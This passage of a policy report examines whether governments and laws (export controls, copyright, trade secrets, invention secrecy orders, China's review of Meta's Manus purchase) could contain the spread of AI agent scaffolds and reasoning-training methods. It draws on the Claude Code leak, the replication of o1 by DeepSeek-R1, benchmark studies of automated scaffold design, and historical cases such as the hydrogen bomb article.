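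A single request can disable this many projects because of how GitHub handles large families of copies. In a note on an earlier Anthropic notice, GitHub (2025) explained that it disabled all 438 repositories in a family because the family had more than a hundred members and Anthropic had alleged that most of them infringed equally. GitHub probably followed the same procedure when it disabled the 8,100. Within hours Anthropic narrowed the later request to one repository and 96 copies, just over 1% of what GitHub had disabled, so GitHub could restore the rest.

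By then a rewrite was already online. Overnight, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's Codex to rebuild the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python, and published the result as Claw-Code. The programmer's stated aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026). Some 100,000 people bookmarked Claw-Code, and it was still up when Jenkins wrote about it on 30 April. (Whether such a rewrite infringes copyright is unsettled.)

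GitHub acted quickly, and it can disable thousands of projects in a day. Jenkins notes that in 2025 it received 2,661 DMCA notices and took down 47,288 repositories, about 18 per notice. Anthropic struggled to identify the right projects. Its request covered thousands of harmless ones but left out the one that mattered most, because the rewrite had the same design but different text. A government that wanted to suppress a technique, rather than a particular piece of code, would have to recognise it in any programming language before people saved copies on their own machines.

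The leak is an imperfect test of what a government could do, because Anthropic was protecting a product and nobody who shared the code risked prison. Under a treaty like the one MIRI drafted, Jin might not have published a rewrite under their own name, and GitHub would have had to remove it regardless of copyright law. That could have kept Claw-Code from reaching 100,000 people, but it probably would still have reached a few hundred determined people.

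Ideas can also spread without any code. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents published in September, describes how Claude Code sets up a helper agent. It explains, for example, that stopping the main agent also stops its helpers, but not the other way round, and that helpers in the background do not ask the user for permission. A competent programmer could build something similar from the description.

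### How much the leaked scaffold was worth

The leak is a less worrying precedent because Claude Code was not an unusually powerful scaffold. It solved 58.0% of the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench-2, the lowest of the ten results that Lee and colleagues list for scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, which anyone could already download, solved 74.7%. METR had also found that Claude Code did no better than a plain ReAct loop on METR's own tasks.

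Much of the design was no longer secret either. Programmers had partly reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, and Nolan reports that an early version had exposed its source code in February 2025. Competitors mainly learned how Anthropic handled many everyday engineering problems and which features it was planning. The leak embarrassed the company but probably didn't make anyone's AI agent much more dangerous.

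The TerminalBench-2 results also contain some evidence that secrecy can work. A scaffold called ForgeCode had the highest score, 81.8%. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from the public code and suspect that it depends on unpublished components. A packaging error like Anthropic's would not expose components that a company keeps on its own servers.

Public scaffolds, however, turn over quickly. For *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, Zaninotto (2026) examined 246 open-source repositories for coding agents. Seven of the 20 most popular did not exist before 2026, and one from June had collected 141,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) by late September. Stars measure popularity rather than performance, and Zaninotto found hardly any proper measurements of which practices work. People copy scaffolds long before anyone knows whether they are good, so a regulator who waited for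 proof that a scaffold was dangerous would usually be too late to stop it spreading.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Methods for training reasoning models are a better test of deliberate secrecy, because they were valuable and nobody leaked them. When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it said that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it reasoned for longer, but it did not publish the method. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

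The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's o1, but published no paper. On 20 January 2025 it released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and described the method. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Kimi, another Chinese team that published in early 2025, among the groups that tried to replicate o1's performance. At least two companies had therefore found a way to replicate it without OpenAI's help.

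The core of DeepSeek's recipe is short. The model gets a mathematics or programming problem whose answer a computer can check, and writes a group of attempts at it. A program gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

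where std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one attempt in four is correct, its $A$ is about 1.7 and that of each wrong attempt about −0.6. After many such problems, DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer solutions and went back to check its own steps, although nobody had given it examples of this.

Anybody can memorise this formula, but using it on a large model takes a computing cluster and good engineers. DeepSeek later reported that R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of several million dollars for the base model. It did not release the training data.

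| Model | Date | Days after o1-preview | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | the general approach and summaries of the model's reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | the method, the weights and the full reasoning |
| s1 | 31 January 2025 | 141 | the method, the weights, the data and the code |

How much of the 130 days did secrecy account for? If OpenAI had published everything at the launch, competitors would still have needed some time to build the software, train a model and test it. Let $L_s$ be the time they took to catch up with a secret method, and $L_o$ the time they would have taken with a published one. Secrecy bought

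$$\Delta = L_s - L_o$$

Here $L_s$ is 130 days counting to the public recipe, or 69 counting to DeepSeek's preview. We cannot observe $L_o$, but it was surely at least a few weeks for a model of this size. The delay was therefore probably less than four months, and perhaps only one or two.

This estimate counts from the launch, though OpenAI must have had the method for some time before that. Outsiders could do little with a technique they had not seen working. From the launch, they learned that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, so they knew where to focus their effort. A company that kept a reasoning model entirely to itself could probably protect the method for longer, but it could not sell access to the model.

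Competition also ended the secrecy sooner than necessary. DeepSeek had a working model in November and chose to publish in January. If neither DeepSeek nor Kimi had published, large companies would still have caught up, but universities would have waited longer for a recipe. A law could have prevented publication in one country, but delaying R1 would have required China's cooperation.

### A reasoning model from a thousand examples

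The small replications that followed show how few resources a recipe can come to need. In *s1* (2025), researchers looked for the simplest way to get a model to reason at length. They chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, paired each with a written-out chain of reasoning, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on these examples.

They also invented budget forcing, which needs no training. If the model reasons for too long, the program cuts it off and prompts it for an answer. If the model is about to stop too early, the program adds the word "Wait" so that it continues, which often leads it to find a mistake. The resulting model beat o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Budget forcing raised its score on one set of competition problems from 50% to 57%.

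The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which happens to be the largest cluster that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. It used less than 3 × 10^19 FLOP, hundreds of times below the level at which developers would have to ask permission.

However, s1 did not rediscover what OpenAI had done. It took its examples of reasoning from a Google model that, unlike o1, showed its reasoning to users. Google had already done the expensive step of training that model to reason. *It's Not That Simple* also found that most of the apparent improvement with longer reasoning came from cutting the model off early, which lowers the scores for short reasoning, and that adding "Wait" contributed little or nothing. The replication was cheap partly because it copied the output of a finished model and partly because it replicated less than it seemed to.

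OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning therefore prevented anyone from fine-tuning a model on it, but reasoning from Google's model was available instead. A later version, s1.1, replaced the Google examples with ones from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). R1's weights are public, so anyone can generate as many examples as they like, and no provider can now prevent this kind of fine-tuning by hiding its own model's reasoning.

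### Whether laboratories publish less

OpenAI had already become more secretive before o1. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The reported motive was to protect Google's competitive position, not to keep dangerous techniques from spreading, though the policies may sometimes have had that effect.

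A six-month embargo is longer than DeepSeek needed to catch up with o1. If customers can see an idea working in a product, competitors might find their own version before the embargo expires. An embargo should delay competitors more when the idea leaves no visible sign, as with a better way to prepare training data. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much the laboratories withhold in total, because they don't see the unpublished papers.

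The laboratories are much more open about scaffolds. OpenAI has developed Codex in public on GitHub since April 2025. Lee and colleagues cite practical guides to building scaffolds that Anthropic published in November 2025 and OpenAI in February 2026. This openness makes commercial sense because the companies sell access to their models, and a customer with a better scaffold gets more out of the model and probably uses it more. OpenAI also helped to fund Lee and colleagues' work on automated scaffold design, and the researchers released their code with it.

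Even if the leading laboratories stopped publishing about scaffolds, many other people would continue. Meta-Harness came from Stanford, MIT and KRAFTON, a video game company, and *AI4AI at Test-Time* came from Salesforce and the University of Illinois. Both projects paid for access to existing models rather than training new ones, and thousands of organisations can afford to do the same. Voluntary restraint at five or six companies would therefore cover most research on large training runs but only a small part of research on scaffolds.

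### Scaffolds that models write

Withholding papers helps only if people cannot easily get the same techniques elsewhere. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, published in August 2026, a strong "builder" model received a set of rules, an example of how to call the weaker "target" model and 195 questions with their answers. The builder could write any program. The researchers then ran that program on the full set of 3,900 questions, with no further changes by the builder.

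The questions came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Of the 72 runs, 57 had GPT-5.4-mini as the target and 15 had the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.49 on average across the four tests, where 1 is perfect. With scaffolds, its average over the 57 runs was 0.76, and every scaffold improved on the unaided score. *AI4AI at Test-Time* highlights the best run, which scored 0.91. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 without a scaffold, and a human-designed scaffold for such questions brought GPT-5.4-mini to 0.94.

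Much of the gain came from ordinary code that did the reasoning instead of the model. For example, in a story like those in BigToM, one of the four tests, a cook fills a jar with salt and somebody swaps the salt for sugar. The question is what the cook thinks is in the jar. The answer is sugar if the cook saw the swap and salt otherwise. The story mentions whether the cook saw it, so a program that can find that sentence can answer without understanding the story. Scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 got every BigToM question right.

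Across the runs with available data, scaffolds that answered more questions with code tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). In one run, code answered every question and scored 0.88 without any contribution from the model the scaffold was meant to help. The remaining errors were mostly on questions that are hard to reduce to rules. On Hi-ToM, which asks about nested beliefs such as what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks, the eight best scaffolds answered almost all of the simplest questions correctly but only 70% of the most deeply nested ones.

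The result still matters, because the builder understood the problem well enough to turn it into a program of about a thousand lines, and anyone who has the program can use it without the builder. This leaves a gap in providers' control over hosted models, since a provider can watch someone use its model to write a scaffold but can't see what the scaffold later does with a downloaded model.

Lee and colleagues have already shown such a transfer from a hosted model to an open-weight one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a scaffold that raised GPT-OSS-120B's average accuracy on three classification tasks to 48.6%. The best human-designed scaffold reached 40.9% and gave the model more than four times as much text.

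A strong builder helps but is not essential. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote scaffolds for itself, its score rose from 0.49 to about 0.66 or 0.71, depending on the coding tool it worked in. Builders typically tested their scaffold only about five times, and more tests did not lead to better results, but more reasoning did. Scaffolds by Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.71 when it built them at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.86 at its highest.

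The builders mostly combined familiar techniques. All 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini enforced a fixed answer format, and 45 included an instruction to reason step by step. These methods have been available in papers and free software for years, so withholding next year's papers would not stop people from using them with existing models.

### How much automated search adds

Meta-Harness has produced the most impressive result for automated design, though this result also needs the most careful reading. With its scaffold, Opus 4.6 solved 76.4% of the tasks on TerminalBench-2, more than with Terminus-KIRA. A Meta-Harness search takes only a few hours.

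But the search started from Terminus-KIRA and another public scaffold, and it improved on its starting point by 1.7 percentage points, or about one and a half of the 89 tasks. Nearly all of the 76.4% therefore came from published human work and from the model. Lee and colleagues also searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, which they defend as normal for this benchmark. They checked the scaffold for task-specific answers, but a scaffold can fit a set of tasks too closely without containing answers to them.

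Their other experiments are more convincing because they kept the test questions separate. The classification scaffold also had the best average score on nine datasets that the search had never used, though it only narrowly beat the best human design, by 73.1% to 70.2%. Lee and colleagues also tested what information the search needs. The agent's best scaffold scored 41.3% on the questions used for the search when the agent saw only the code and scores of earlier attempts, and 56.7% when it could also read detailed logs of what had gone wrong. People get such logs whenever they run a scaffold themselves, so a ban on publication would not keep this information from them.

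Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, looked at what kind of improvement Meta-Harness produces. A scaffold might make a model succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes, or it might let the model do tasks it could never do before. To tell these apart, they ran every task many times and measured the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts. If the model solves task *i* with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, this share is

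$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

for *N* tasks. At *k* = 1 it is the ordinary success rate. At large *k* it shows how many tasks are within the model's reach at all.

On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, the new scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate by 25 points on a single attempt but by only 3 points with 64 attempts. The old scaffold had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once, and the new one solved 49 of these and seven others. On a single attempt, the small model with the new scaffold scored 16 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B with the old one. The larger model was ahead from the eleventh attempt onwards, and led by 4 points after 64.

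On difficult questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, none of the 40 scaffolds from one automated search made an 8-billion-weight model perform as well as a 32-billion-weight model with the ordinary scaffold.

Kim and colleagues also found cases where a scaffold let a model do something it couldn't do before. One question was who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search, so the model never found the article on the producer in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the name the model had just found, and the model answered correctly 122 times. This fits the idea that scaffolds extend what a model can do mainly by giving it information or tools it lacked.

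For misuse, the value of a scaffold like the one for LawBench depends heavily on the number of attempts. Somebody who can try a hundred times and recognise a success would gain little from it, while somebody with only one chance would gain much more.

### What withholding papers could still delay

Withholding scaffolds could plausibly slow automated search. Meta-Harness started from good public scaffolds, and nobody knows how far it would have got from a bad one. If Terminus-KIRA's code had been secret, the search would have had to start from the weaker public scaffold, which scored 62.9%. It might have found the missing improvements in a few hours or got stuck.

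That option is largely gone for the techniques we have now, because the good starting points and the search method are both public. *HERO* (2026), from October, took the code that Lee and colleagues had released in March, replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model that writes the scaffolds, and ran it on four new benchmarks. The researchers had to change how the program reads its data but could keep the search procedure. Such work still takes some unwritten skill, and a lack of such skill has slowed weapons programmes in the past, but coding agents now supply part of it.

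Withholding a technique makes more sense when testing it takes a lot of compute and time. To find a better method of reasoning training, a group has to train models, and each failed idea uses up both. A hint about what works can save months, which is why o1's launch was so useful to competitors. A hint saves much less time with scaffolds, because an agent can try a new one on a few hundred questions in minutes.

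Automated search also needs tasks with answers that a program can check quickly, as all the experiments here had. In hacking, an attacker can often set up a copy of the target and see at once whether an exploit works, so an agent could probably rediscover a secret hacking scaffold. In biology, only someone with a laboratory can find out whether a procedure succeeded. A secret scaffold for planning biology experiments would therefore be harder to rediscover, and developers would have a better reason not to publish it.

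## What export, copyright and secrecy law can reach

A developer needs no law to keep a scaffold unpublished, but a government needs one to stop other people from publishing it or passing it on. The United States and China already have several laws that restrict how technical knowledge spreads, though legislators designed them for weapons, inventions and business secrets rather than prompts.

### US export controls

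The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and know-how, including many items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them and issues the licences. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines "export" to include both sending software abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. Talking with that person or letting them read the code can count as a release.

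If BIS controlled the export of a company's secret recipe for training reasoning models, the company would need a licence before an engineer could explain the recipe to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, just as it would to send the recipe to China. Colleagues with green cards do not count as foreign persons. This would seriously restrict American AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers.

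But if the company posted the same recipe on its website, it would not need a licence. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes unclassified technology and software that the public can get and pass on without restriction. Posting it on the internet or handing it out at a conference open to the interested public is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to a foreign co-author or journal editor, as long as the author intends to make it public if the journal accepts it.

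Section 734.8 similarly excludes the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion applies even if no journal ever accepts the work.

Export rules give companies a reason to publish, because a company can discuss a controlled technique freely with its foreign staff once the technique is public. Under a note to Section 734.8, research results become subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep them proprietary. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo would probably make a paper subject to the EAR until the embargo ended.

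For most destinations, an item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if it is on the Commerce Control List, and no entry on the list seems to cover general-purpose scaffolds. An American company can therefore send even a secret scaffold to customers in most countries without a licence.

BIS could add an entry to its control list, and it can control an item temporarily while it decides on a permanent classification. It did this in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. It could do the same for an unusually dangerous scaffold that its developer still kept secret, but the control would not apply to a similar scaffold that somebody else had published.

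BIS has also made exceptions to the exclusion for published material, including two in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Some published encryption software stays under export control unless its source code meets certain conditions. Computer files for making guns also stay under control if someone posts them online in a form that a machine tool can use directly.

In principle, BIS could add scaffolds to these exceptions. The rule on guns would be an awkward model because it covers machine-ready files but not published explanations of how a gun works. A coding agent can turn an explanation of a scaffold into a working program, so a rule that covered only finished code would delay people by perhaps an afternoon. A rule that also covered explanations would restrict ordinary technical writing and would probably conflict with American free-speech rulings.

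The EAR can restrict help more easily than information. Separate rules restrict what US persons do anywhere in the world to support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes and some foreign military intelligence. A US person who helped such a programme adapt a freely available scaffold could break these rules even if the scaffold needed no licence. The rules make it harder to acquire scaffold-building skills that aren't written down, but anyone can still download a scaffold.

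### The international exception for public knowledge

The United States coordinates many of its export controls with 41 other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. The members include Japan, India, Russia and most of Europe, but not China.

Wassenaar's General Technology Note excludes technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. A companion note excludes public-domain software. The members define "in the public domain" as available without restrictions on further dissemination, and specify that copyright restrictions do not remove that status. A scaffold under an ordinary open-source licence therefore counts as being in the public domain, even though its author still owns the copyright.

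The exclusion for basic research would protect less of the work on scaffolds, because it covers work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, and most papers on scaffolds have a practical aim. But the exclusion is unnecessary once a paper is public.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members decide by consensus, so any of them, including Russia, could block an attempt to narrow the exception for published material. A country can adopt stricter rules alone, as the United States did for 3D-printable gun files, but programmers elsewhere could still publish. DeepSeek published its training method for R1 from China, where Wassenaar's rules do not apply.

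### From model weights to chips

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models but exempted open-weight models. According to the US Government Accountability Office, companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025. BIS announced that month that it would withdraw the rule.

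The withdrawal became formal only on 19 November 2026, through BIS's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS had never enforced the old rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights has gone from the control list. That entry covered only the weights, so someone who had found a better way to prompt a closed model could publish it without exporting anything the entry controlled.

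The new rule restricts access to computing power. An exporter of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a lot of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed. An H100 has a rating of roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

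This could make it much harder for a Chinese company to train a frontier model on rented American chips. It would do little to contain scaffolds, because a cluster just under the threshold could complete the 60-scaffold search imagined earlier in an hour or two.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are a plausible chokepoint because few companies can make them. A 1,700-line scaffold has no obvious equivalent.

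### Copyright

Copyright gives a program's author control over copies of its code, but not over the method the code implements. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, however the author describes it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property has a similar rule, which binds China as well as the United States.

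Copyright could protect ReAct's program against copying without permission, but it could not stop someone from writing another program that has a model think, call a tool and read the result.

A rewrite can still infringe copyright if it copies more than the method. American courts sometimes protect a program's structure as well as its exact wording, and the copyright owner controls translations and other adaptations. Claw-Code's legal status is doubtful because a court might regard a Python version of Claude Code as a translation.

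The safer method is a "clean room". One team studies the original program and describes what it does. Another team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the description. This used to take a lot of paid work, but coding agents can now do most of it cheaply. (They also create a new legal problem, since a model may have seen the original code during its training.)

Copyright is weaker still for some of these techniques. The US Copyright Office does not register short phrases, so nobody can own the instruction to think step by step, though a system prompt of several pages might qualify. American law also requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. If an AI agent designed and wrote a scaffold with little human contribution, the copyright may belong to nobody.

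The main difficulty for a regulator is that copyright belongs to authors, and most people who publish scaffolds want others to use them. Their licences typically allow anyone to copy and change the code. Even an owner who objects may achieve little. For example, Anthropic's takedown requests removed copies of Claude Code but left Claw-Code online.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law can protect a method as well as code. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. A company that publishes a technique gives up this protection.

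If an employee steals a secret scaffold and posts it online, the company can sue the employee, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. These penalties probably deter many people from leaking. But they do not make the technique secret again, and it would be very difficult to stop thousands of strangers from using something they found on a public website.

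The Act also permits competitors to work out a secret for themselves, through reverse engineering or independent discovery. OpenAI would have had no trade secret claim against a company that merely saw o1 perform well and developed its own method.

Engineers who change jobs may not take files or confidential designs, but they can take their general skill. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court cannot keep someone out of a new job merely because of what that person knows. California, where several leading AI companies are based, also voids nearly all non-compete agreements. Skilled engineers can therefore move between these companies and build similar scaffolds at each.

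Trade secret law is most useful for components that a company keeps on its own servers, like the ones Lee and colleagues suspect are behind ForgeCode's high score. It works only as long as the company wants to keep them secret, and the company can publish them without the government's permission.

### Invention secrecy orders

The US government has one power that can silence inventors who want to publish. Patents, unlike copyright, can cover a method, but inventors have to disclose the method to get one. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to interrupt this process:

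1. An inventor applies for a patent.
2. The Patent and Trademark Office shows the application to defence agencies if its subject might affect national security.
3. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent.
4. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly.

An inventor who breaks a secrecy order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. The order can apply to a private person who did the work without government money, although the inventor can claim compensation. In recent years about 6,000 orders have been in force at a time.

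The government might use a secrecy order against a company that tried to patent a powerful method for training hacking agents. The order would also matter under export law, because the EAR normally exclude information in published patents and open applications, but not information under a secrecy order.

The power to impose secrecy orders is strong but almost irrelevant to free software, because the procedure starts with a patent application and people who write scaffolds rarely file one before posting their code. Patent examination takes years, and a popular scaffold may be out of date in months. A secrecy order also does not bind anyone who discovers the same method independently and never applies for a patent.

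### Meta's purchase of Manus

China has tried a different approach by blocking the sale of Manus, whose main asset was its skill in building scaffolds. Manus sells a general-purpose AI agent that can carry out long tasks such as research and data analysis. Its Chinese founders built a scaffold around other companies' models rather than train their own. The business moved to Singapore and announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

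Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. But in January China's Commerce Ministry announced an investigation into whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade and foreign investment (Liao, 2026, *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*).

China's technology export controls can apply to know-how as well as finished products. The International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal* explains that, depending on the technology, officials may consider whether algorithms, source code, training methods or related know-how need approval before they leave the country. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that the question in Meta's acquisition of Manus was what counts as a technology export when the asset is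 a team, a system and the knowledge of how to run it.

China never answered that question in public. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that on 27 April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to reverse it. The legal basis was therefore the rules on foreign investment. The office belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which gave no reasons, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Export controls were part of the investigation, but we do not know whether officials thought Manus had broken them.

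Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the investment review to undo an international AI deal. The review reached far, since the buyer was American and the company it bought was in Singapore. But China had leverage over the founders. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the authorities called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country.

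The order eventually worked. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own employees to stop using the product (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 1 September, Manus announced that it was independent again under its founding team.

Did this slow the spread of Manus's methods? Probably very little, because the company had already given many of them away. Five months before the sale, Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, explained what the team had learned from rebuilding its scaffold four times. The advice is specific enough to use:

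- Keep the beginning of the text identical from one step to the next, so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. With Claude Sonnet, this cut the price of the reused input from $3 to $0.30 per million tokens.
- Save long documents as files and keep only their locations in the text, so that the model can open them again when it needs them.
- Have the model keep rewriting a to-do list. A typical Manus task took about 50 tool calls, and the list puts the goals back at the end of the text, where the model is less likely to lose track of them.
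- Leave failed actions in the text, because a model that can see its mistakes is less likely to repeat them.

Ji described later changes to the scaffold in a public webinar. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Schmid, 2025) summarised the webinar on 4 December, less than four weeks before the sale. Anyone, including Meta, could use this advice, and the Chinese order did not affect it.

The sale would also have given Meta things such as the full source code, the customers and a team that knew which ideas had failed. The order may have made more difference to these, since Meta could not keep the team. But former Manus employees kept working at Meta in Singapore during the investigation, and about four months passed between the announcement and the order. Meta's engineers were unlikely to forget what their new colleagues had told them, even if Meta returned the company.

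Blocking a sale therefore seems more useful for stopping a competitor from acquiring a good team than for containing what the team knows. Blocking this sale might have worked better if Manus had published nothing and China had acted before the two companies started working together. Even then, a rival could have hired a few of the engineers unless China had also stopped them from leaving.

### Bills on sharing know-how

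An American president would find it hard to restrict publications by emergency order. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, generally doesn't let a president restrict trade in information and informational materials, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act comes closest. He introduced the bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after the release of DeepSeek-R1. It would ban importing AI technology and intellectual property from China and exporting them to China. It would also stop Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations of concern, and from investing in Chinese AI. Congress has not passed it.

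The research ban could limit the spread of unwritten skill, which people often acquire by working together. The bill's effect on published techniques is less clear. Courts would have to decide whether posting a paper that people in China can read is an export, and whether downloading a Chinese paper is an import. If they treated downloading as an import but not posting as an export, the law would mainly deprive American researchers of Chinese techniques.

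Other proposals from the same period concern things that are easier to identify. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of chips through the cloud. The SAFE Research Act would withhold federal research money from scientists who work with certain foreign institutions. In December 2025 Congress passed restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI companies. None of these measures would prevent a programmer from posting a scaffold publicly.

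The table shows what each tool could do to a new technique.

| Tool | What it can delay | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls, including deemed exports | Transfer of a secret technique to foreign companies or staff, if BIS lists it | Published papers and code; work that starts abroad |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Transfer of listed, unpublished technology from member countries | Anything in the public domain; exports from China |
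| US controls on chips and remote access | Large-scale training and use of models by Chinese companies | Scaffolds that need only a few hundred chips or fewer |
| Copyright | Verbatim copying, if the owner objects | The method; independent rewrites; code under an open licence |
| Trade secret law | Leaks of unpublished code and recipes | Independent discovery; general skill; techniques the owner publishes |
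| US invention secrecy orders | Disclosure of a method in a patent application | Techniques that nobody tries to patent |
| China's investment review | Transfer of a team and its code to a foreign buyer | Methods already published; what the buyer has already learned |
| Hawley's bill, if Congress passed it | Joint research and private transfers between the US and China | Research in other countries; possibly public papers and code |

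## What past attempts to restrain technical knowledge achieved

No government seems to have used any of these laws to stop someone from publishing a scaffold, so the best evidence on whether such a ban would work comes from other attempts to restrict technical knowledge. The US government tried to keep the design of the hydrogen bomb secret and to stop encryption software from leaving the country. MIRI's draft treaty cites nuclear secrecy and the encryption controls as precedents. The Dutch government required a virologist to get an export licence for a paper on bird flu. OpenAI held back one of its language models.

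| Case | What the restriction covered | Who enforced it | How long it delayed the spread | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | The technical parts of a magazine article | A federal court | About six months | A newspaper printed similar information |
| Encryption software, 1990s | Exports, including posting code online | The US State Department, later the Commerce Department | Hardly at all for free software, years for some commercial products | The government relaxed the rules |
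| Bird flu papers, 2011–2012 | Two scientific papers | A US advisory board and the Dutch government | Nine months at most | Both governments accepted publication |
| GPT-2, 2019 | The weights of the largest version | OpenAI alone | About six months | Two students built a copy, and OpenAI later released the original |

### The hydrogen bomb article

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. This "born secret" rule applies even to a private person who has never seen a classified document, and it lasts until officials declassify the information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the earlier law but kept the rule.

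The main test came in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine, over an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine had sent the Department of Energy a copy to check the facts, then refused when officials offered to help rewrite the secret parts.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal district court in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction that barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing the technical material until the case was over. Judge Warren acknowledged that this was a prior restraint, an order stopping publication in advance, which American courts almost never allow. But the Supreme Court had once suggested an exception for information such as troop movements in wartime, and Warren held that the article fell within it. He also found that publication would probably violate the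 Atomic Energy Act and would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country skip some blind alleys in building a bomb. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, because that takes a large industry and many skilled people. His example of a blind alley was a team of French physicists in the 1930s who did not fully account for neutrons from one fission setting off further fissions. No nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

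The magazine argued that all the information was already public. Warren disagreed, and added that it takes expertise to find the relevant pieces and put them together. This reasoning would apply to a scaffold, which is often a new combination of published techniques.

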